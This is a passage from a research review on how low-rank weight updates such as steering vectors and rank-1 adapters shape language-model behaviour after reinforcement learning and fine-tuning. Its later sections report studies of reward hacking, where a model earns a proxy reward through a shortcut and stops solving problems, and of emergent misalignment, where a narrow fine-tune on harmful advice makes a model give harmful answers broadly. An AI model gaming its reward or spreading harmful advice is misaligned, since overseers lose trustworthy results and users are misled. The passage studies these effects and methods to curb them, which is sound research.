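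Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained such vectors with RLVR on mathematics problems and froze all the original weights. They used RLOO, which compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. In most runs they trained a vector at only one layer, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B means 3,584 trainable numbers.

The table shows the model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Except where noted, it sampled its tokens, as it did during training. The last column is calculated from these averages.

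| Model | Average accuracy | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3% | 0% |
| Base model, greedy decoding | 24.8% | 36% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 51% |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9% | 77% |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1% | 87% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 97% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% | 100% |

Vectors at all layers nearly matched full fine-tuning. Changing what the model writes, without new read vectors, was therefore enough for almost all of the benchmark gain. If full training works similarly, a detailed description of the read vectors may explain little of the improvement. This would also fit Ye and colleagues' finding that write vectors agree more closely with each other than read vectors do.

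The second row shows that part of the gain requires no training. Choosing the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding), instead of sampling, raises the base model's accuracy by 10.5 points. This part of the gain is proportionally even larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where greedy decoding raises accuracy from 11.7% to 21.5% and full fine-tuning raises it to 26.4%. About two-thirds of that model's gain could therefore come from less random token choices. Sinii and colleagues suggest that single-layer vectors fall short of the full gain mainly because they do not reduce this randomness enough.

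### What the vectors write in the last two layers

The last layer's vector is the easiest to interpret because no later layer processes it, so it adds a fixed amount to each token's score. Sinii and colleagues compared this vector with the directions that stand for individual tokens. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best match was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37.

Although the vector is the same at every position, it changes the outcome mainly where "To" is already fairly likely. For example, adding 2 to the score of "To" would raise a probability of 30% to about 76%, but a probability of 0.01% only to about 0.07%. On 1,000 problems, the largest increases were for "To" as the first word of the answer.

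Sinii and colleagues then put "To" at the start of every answer and let the untrained model continue. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the last layer's vector and, based on the figures in the table, more than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. Because the word is the same for every problem, the improvement cannot come from hints about a particular one.

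In the example from Cai and colleagues, the base model began its wrong answer with the same word, "To", and training replaced it with "Alright". The useful opening therefore seems to depend on the model. In both studies, training changes how an answer starts, but it doesn't favor the same word.

The effect is weaker in Llama. Its last-layer vector has no close match among the tokens (the highest cosine similarity is 0.12), but it mainly promotes "Step" as the first word. Starting each answer with "Step" also improved the untrained model. With greedy decoding, adding the word worked better than adding the vector, which also disturbs the token scores later in the answer.

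Of all the directions discussed here, the last-layer vector in Qwen comes closest to having a behavioral function, because a person can describe what it writes and a simple replacement reproduces most of its effect. When Sinii and colleagues trained on a different set of problems, the vectors again promoted "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama. But biasing the first word of an answer is hardly a reasoning skill, and Sinii and colleagues do not report whether the vectors affect abilities other than mathematics.

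The vector added at the second-to-last layer still passes through the last layer. To find which part of that layer matters, Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points. When they added it after the last layer, it worked only about as well as the last layer's own vector. When they added it after the last layer's attention but before its feed-forward part, it kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. Most of the effect therefore does not depend on that layer's attention.

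In Qwen, the remainder was traced to the value matrix of a single attention head. A head outputs a weighted average of value vectors from different positions, and the weights add up to 1, so adding the same vector to every value adds that vector to the output. The head passes the vector on to the feed-forward part without changing the attention weights. In Llama, no single head accounted for the remainder.

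Besides "To", this vector promotes words about procedure, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and symbols that start a new line or a comment in Python code. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the procedural words may keep the model from ending its answer too early. They did not test this by inserting the words, although they did run that test with "To".

### Different directions with similar effects

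Vectors in the middle layers work best, but they are the hardest to interpret because many later layers process them. Sinii and colleagues tracked how each vector shifts Qwen's internal state across later layers. The shift is fairly consistent from token to token, but at later layers it is nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for that layer. They infer that different layers rely on different mechanisms.

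However, the vectors at every layer but the last produce similar average shifts at the end of the model, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The last layer's vector is the exception, at about 0.21. So training can find very different write vectors at different layers that push the final scores in much the same direction.

Two write vectors can have low similarity and still do the same thing, so tests of whether a function recurs across runs should also compare the vectors' effects on the output. But some directions work less well than others. At layers 14 and 15, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors that had to be perpendicular to the original ones, and the new vectors performed worse.

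They also moved complete sets of vectors between related models, such as from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. A score of 1 means the borrowed vectors helped as much as the model's own. Thirteen of the 14 transfers helped, but the median score was only about 0.34. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.94 in the instruction-tuned version. The one transfer that made the model worse, with a score of −0.34, was from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of what the vectors write therefore still works after the model is trained further, but much of it depends on the particular weights that process it.

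## Interventions that test which behaviours the directions carry

Researchers can find out what a model loses without a direction by removing it and testing the model, whereas describing what the direction reads or writes does not show this. Most such tests have used only mathematics problems, but Ye and colleagues tested finished rank-1 models on instruction following, general knowledge and safety. In a separate experiment, they repeatedly discarded everything but the top direction during training.

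### Discarding the smaller directions during training

In the training experiment, called periodic rank-1 substitution, the model trains normally with GRPO for 10 steps. The researchers then decompose each matrix's total change since the start of training, add only its rank-1 component to the original weights, and continue training for another 10 steps. The read and write vectors can change at every substitution, so later training can still replace the directions found first.

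Ye and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, and to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. Both models received clearly lower training rewards than under ordinary GRPO, but their test accuracy was only slightly lower.

The researchers conclude that the smaller directions mainly raise the reward on training problems without helping on new ones, which they call implicit reward overfitting. They link this to evidence that a model trained by reinforcement learning can solve fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts at each. If the connection holds, training with periodic substitution should reduce this shortfall.

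A model can overfit in the usual sense only if it trains on the same problems more than once. Each update uses 32 problems, so one pass through GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems would take about 234 updates. Until problems repeat, the training reward measures performance on problems new to the model, as test accuracy does.

The gap in reward could have other causes. The training reward includes the steps right after each cut, when the model has just lost part of what it learned. Training also samples answers with some randomness. If the test used less random sampling, directions that mainly make the model's choices less random would raise the training reward but not the test accuracy.

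The test results agree with the success of rank-1 adapters, although training could use every direction between one cut and the next. Both models also did worse on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. Ye and colleagues thought the repeated changes to the weights might have caused the lower scores, so they also tried a single cut after training.

### Rank-1 models outside mathematics

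This experiment used rank-1 versions of five fully trained models, with the top direction enlarged as in the mathematics tests. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, MMLU tests general knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU that requires more reasoning. Each cell shows the fully trained model's score, followed by the rank-1 version's score.

| Model | IF-Eval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
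|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 35.4 → 41.9 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

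The rank-1 versions of all models except the Llama model scored lower on every benchmark, with one exception on IF-Eval. Ye and colleagues propose that the top direction "acts as a switch to activate reasoning capabilities" and that the smaller directions preserve safety, knowledge and instruction following.

But the base model already had those abilities, so removing the entire update would restore them completely. The smaller directions can therefore preserve them only by offsetting damage from the top direction. The enlarged top direction may do much more damage than the original one did, and checking this requires the base model's scores.

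Ye and colleagues give such scores for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be the starting point for Qwen2.5-7B-R1.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Full update | Enlarged top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| SafetyBench | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

Full training lowered three of the scores by less than a point each, while the enlarged top direction alone lowered them by 3.5 to 5.1 points. The reported errors are between 1.2 and 1.9 points, so no single drop is conclusive, but all three scores fell. The enlarged direction therefore probably makes the rank-1 model worse than a model with no update.

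The smaller directions need not have offset any of this damage in the fully trained model. If the enlargement was about fivefold, as in the DAPO run of Cai and colleagues, and the damage grows in proportion to size, the top direction alone would have lowered scores at its original size by about 0.8 points on IF-Eval, 0.7 on MMLU and 1.0 on SafetyBench. The fully trained model's losses were similar, at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 points.

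The rank-1 model gained 4.6 points on MMLU-Pro, or 58% of the 7.9 points gained through full training. If the top direction controlled reasoning in general, it should have recovered more of the gain, since MMLU-Pro depends partly on reasoning.

The losses were also similar in the four models other than Llama, all between 2.6 and 4.5 points on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and SafetyBench. If the smaller directions held separate abilities, the losses would probably vary more across models and benchmarks. One possible common cause is random sampling. Ye and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9 or 0.95, which keeps the sampling probabilities close to the model's own. A rank-1 model that was less certain of each token would choose wrong ones more often on every test, even if it knew as much. Repeating the tests with greedy decoding would remove this effect.

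The Llama model went through two stages of SFT as well as GRPO, and its rank-1 version gained 21 points on SafetyBench. Ye and colleagues suggest that the truncation undid some of the forgetting caused by SFT. In this model, the discarded directions evidently harmed the tested abilities more than they preserved them.

The singular values also give limited support for treating the top direction as special. Ye and colleagues list only 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-R1's 196 matrices as having a second singular value at most 70% of the first, and none of the 20 is a query, key or value matrix. In the other 176, the truncation discarded a second singular value more than 70% as large as the one it kept.

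These results do not show that the top direction has a behavioural function, because strengthening it changes many scores at once and nobody has described what its read vectors respond to. SafetyBench tests whether a model picks the right answers to questions about safety, not whether it refuses dangerous requests, so the drop in its score is not evidence of more harmful behaviour.

### Directions that change when a model cheats

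Reward hacking is a more specific behavior to look for, in which a model earns a high reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 mathematics problems in a setting with such a shortcut. They measured both the proxy reward used in training, which the model could earn through the shortcut, and the true reward, with the shortcut removed.

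In ordinary training, the proxy reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505 and later fell to zero, so the model had stopped solving the problems.

Deng and colleagues compared the top write vector of each weight update at steps 20 and 80. In a run without hacking, the average cosine similarity was around 0.8 for nearly every type of matrix. In the hacking run, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and similarity sometimes fell below 0.1 in the worst layers. The top five write vectors showed a similar gap.

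Some similarity is expected because the update at step 80 includes all the changes made by step 20. If the steps were equally long and unrelated to each other, the two complete updates would have a cosine similarity of √(20/80), or 0.5. The hacking run's average of about 0.6 does not by itself show a strongly consistent direction. However, the 0.5 baseline is for complete updates and may not apply to top write vectors.

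The rotation may also have little to do with cheating. Between steps 20 and 80, the hacking run switched from one way of earning rewards to another, while the other run kept improving at the same task. Switching from one honest method to another might rotate the direction just as much. Noise could also turn the direction further once nearly every answer earns the reward, because most groups of answers then have no differences in reward to learn from.

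### Restricting the write vectors

Deng and colleagues then tried to prevent hacking by restricting the directions in which training could write. They first ran a small number of supervised training steps on clean data and decomposed the resulting weight update. Let U contain its top K write vectors, and let Λ be a diagonal matrix of their singular values, divided by their sum. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each gradient G with

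UΛUᵀG.

This removes the parts of the gradient outside the span of the K trusted write vectors and gives more weight to the write vectors with larger singular values. It does not constrain the read vectors. With K = 1, the formula becomes u(uᵀG), so every projected gradient has the same write vector, u.

The table shows the true reward for this method, ordinary training, and two methods that favor smoother or more stable solutions.

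| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The restriction delayed the collapse. With one trusted direction, the proxy reward did not reach the hacking level in 400 steps. With five or ten, the model avoided hacking until about step 200.

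Two passes through the data end at almost the same point. If the batch size counts answers, the settings imply that each step uses 2,048 answers, eight for each of 256 problems, so one pass takes about 95 steps and two take about 190. The last column is therefore weak evidence about whether five or ten directions protect the true reward in a longer run.

The peaks differ by less than 0.04, so the main benefit is that the restricted models kept the accuracy that ordinary training briefly reached. This could be partly because the restriction slows all learning. The restriction also gives training information from clean data that the other methods lacked. Training with random write vectors, at a learning rate that produced equally large weight changes, would show how much of the benefit depends on the particular directions.

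The optimizer may also loosen the restriction. Suppose K = 1 and Adam receives the projected gradients. The entry in row i and column j of the projected gradient is uᵢhⱼ, where h = Gᵀu changes from step to step and u is fixed. Adam's running average of the gradient is then uᵢ times the average of hⱼ, and the square root of its running average of squares is |uᵢ| times the square root of the average of hⱼ². Adam divides the average by this square root, which cancels |uᵢ|, so the update depends on uᵢ only through its sign.

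The weights would therefore move along the vector of signs of u instead of u itself. If the entries of u are roughly normally distributed, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is √(2/π), or about 0.80. With several trusted directions, Adam could move the weights even farther outside the permitted set. Projecting Adam's output instead of its input would enforce the restriction exactly.

This experiment delayed cheating without lowering mathematical accuracy. Of the reinforcement-learning experiments on finished or partial directions, it comes closest to changing one behaviour without affecting another. It does not identify a direction for cheating, because the restriction removes almost every write direction at once and the read vectors remain undescribed. Deng and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and it covers only one 3-billion-parameter model and one kind of loophole.

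### Rank-1 adapters that make a model broadly misaligned

Supervised fine-tuning provides a clearer case of one direction changing a model's behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with a single rank-1 adapter, which adds only one read vector and one write vector to the whole model. They also reported a sharp transition during training, when the adapter's direction suddenly turned.

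Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. They then alternated training on harmful and safe advice, saving the adapter every five steps. To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another language model score the answers for alignment and coherence.

The adapter again made the model misaligned. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure it, and later harmful training did not bring the problem back. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again, so the apparent cure had depended largely on the difference in length.

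They measured turning as the cosine similarity between v₊ − v and v₋ − v, where v is the adapter vector at the current step, v₋ the vector five steps earlier and v₊ the vector five steps later. A straight path gives −1, a complete reversal gives +1, and unrelated movements before and after the current step give about 0.

The rank-1 adapter's direction turned sharply near step 200 of the first phase, but misalignment did not change at that point. In later phases the rate of turning rose and fell many times, whether the training data were harmful or safe. A turn in the adapter's direction is therefore not a reliable sign that the model is acquiring a harmful behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because Rao and colleagues measured turning in a rank-1 adapter and misalignment in a rank-32 adapter.

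A rank-1 adapter can produce part of a higher-rank adapter's effect, but not necessarily all of it. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examines a bias towards harmless tasks that appears when models predict a coin flip in the user's part of a conversation. In Qwen2.5-14B, rank-1 adapters trained on risky sports or financial advice left about half of this bias in place, while rank-32 adapters removed far more. The training data contained no coin flips or similar choices, so the adapters' effect extended well beyond the training task.

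Experiments disagree on how LoRA rank affects misalignment. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), misalignment rose steadily as the rank increased from 4 to 128, although the model's traits drifted in nearly the same direction at every rank. Each setting had only one training run. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, an article from the research organization FAR.AI, instead reports that misalignment peaked at ranks around 50, but the rates were only about 2%, so small differences between ranks mean little.

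A direction with a stable function should also recur when the training data change. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tests this on 32-billion-parameter Qwen and Olmo models. The researchers computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model as the difference between two averages of its internal activations. Removing a model's own direction made it less misaligned, but removing the direction taken from a version of the same base model trained on insecure code made it more misaligned.

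Earlier evidence for one shared misalignment direction came mostly from models trained on medical, sports and financial advice. These datasets are similar, which may be why the models converged. This test also uses directions in the activations rather than in ΔW, so it does not directly measure whether two rank-1 adapters would learn the same write vector.

The rank-1 adapter remains strong evidence that one read vector and one write vector can cause a large change in behavior. But the change is broad, and a general shift in how the model answers could explain it. Describing the read vector would help show whether it detects particular requests or responds to almost everything.

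### Teaching refusals with rank-1 adapters

A useful way to test whether two behaviours are separate is to teach a model one and check whether it keeps the other. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, did this with supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. Before this training, their three R1-distilled models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, reasoned well but answered many harmful requests.

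Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward matrices made them about as safe and mostly preserved their accuracy in mathematics, science and programming. On the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 gave the best trade-off of any rank tested between safety and AIME accuracy, and nearly the best between safety and GPQA accuracy.

Adapting only the up matrices worked as well as adapting all the feed-forward matrices, and better on programming. Restricting these adapters to 16 middle layers out of 48 worked almost as well, but using early or late layers worked less well. In the middle-layer version, the model learned to refuse through changes to just 16 read vectors and 16 write vectors.

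The update from full fine-tuning was much less concentrated. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report a stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) of about 40 to 100 for most layers. Stable rank is 1 divided by the top direction's energy share, so that direction held about 1% to 2.5% of the energy in those layers. One direction per matrix can therefore be enough for refusal even when unrestricted training spreads its changes over many.

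One explanation of the trade-off comes from a simplified linear model that learns a base task and then a fine-tuning task. The fine-tuning inputs contain faint traces of the base-task inputs, but these traces don't affect the correct outputs. With full training, the model eventually learns to ignore the traces, which erases the base task. A low-rank update must use its limited directions to reduce the largest errors first, so the model learns the new task before it starts erasing the old one.

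If the new task needs r₀ directions and the adapter has r, the remaining r − r₀ directions erase parts of the base task. The resulting loss is at most about

C(r − r₀) / s,

where C is the loss after erasing the whole task and s is the stable rank of the base task's weights. One unnecessary direction could erase up to 83% of a task with a stable rank of 1.2, but less than 1% of one with a stable rank of 118.5.

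This explains how a small adapter can limit interference, but it assumes that training continues until the model has learned to ignore even the faint traces. It also assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular sets of inputs, which may not be true of real refusals and reasoning.

In a further experiment, the researchers tried to preserve instruction following instead of reasoning in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and LoRA did not give a good trade-off. They suggest that instruction following has fewer dimensions and is easier to damage. The model was also much smaller and had different prior training, so the experiment does not show that the number of dimensions caused the result.

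The refusal adapters meet one important condition for having a behavioural function, because they strongly change one behaviour while leaving several others nearly intact. How specific the refusals are is less clear, because the tests include no harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. An adapter that triggers refusals in response to alarming words could do well on every test.

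### Preference training

No published study appears to have divided the weight update from preference training into directions for politeness, refusal, factual accuracy or similar functions. This applies to both DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually uses a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. Cai and colleagues' DPO experiment measured only how well the top direction preserved mathematical performance.

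Studies often find that one direction in a model's activations controls much of its refusal behavior, but more than one direction of ΔW may have created that behavior. For example, 20 matrices in different layers could each respond to a different sign of danger and all write towards the same refusal direction. Removing that direction from the activations would stop the refusals, but no single read vector would explain when the model refuses.

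Preference data also make behaviours hard to separate. If the preferred answer is both more polite and more accurate, training reinforces both qualities, so the top singular direction may mix them.

Researchers could avoid this by building pairs of answers that differ in only one quality. They could train one model on pairs that differ in politeness, another on pairs that differ in accuracy, and a third on both sets. If the directions have separate functions, some directions from the third model should affect only politeness and others only accuracy, and their effects should match those in the first two models. Repeating the runs with new random seeds would show whether the same division appears each time.

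The two tests that Masiak and colleagues developed for backdoors would also work for refusal. They name refusal as a suitable behaviour, and a program can usually detect it. Politeness and accuracy are matters of degree, so testing them would require graded scores and a decision about how much change counts as losing the behaviour.
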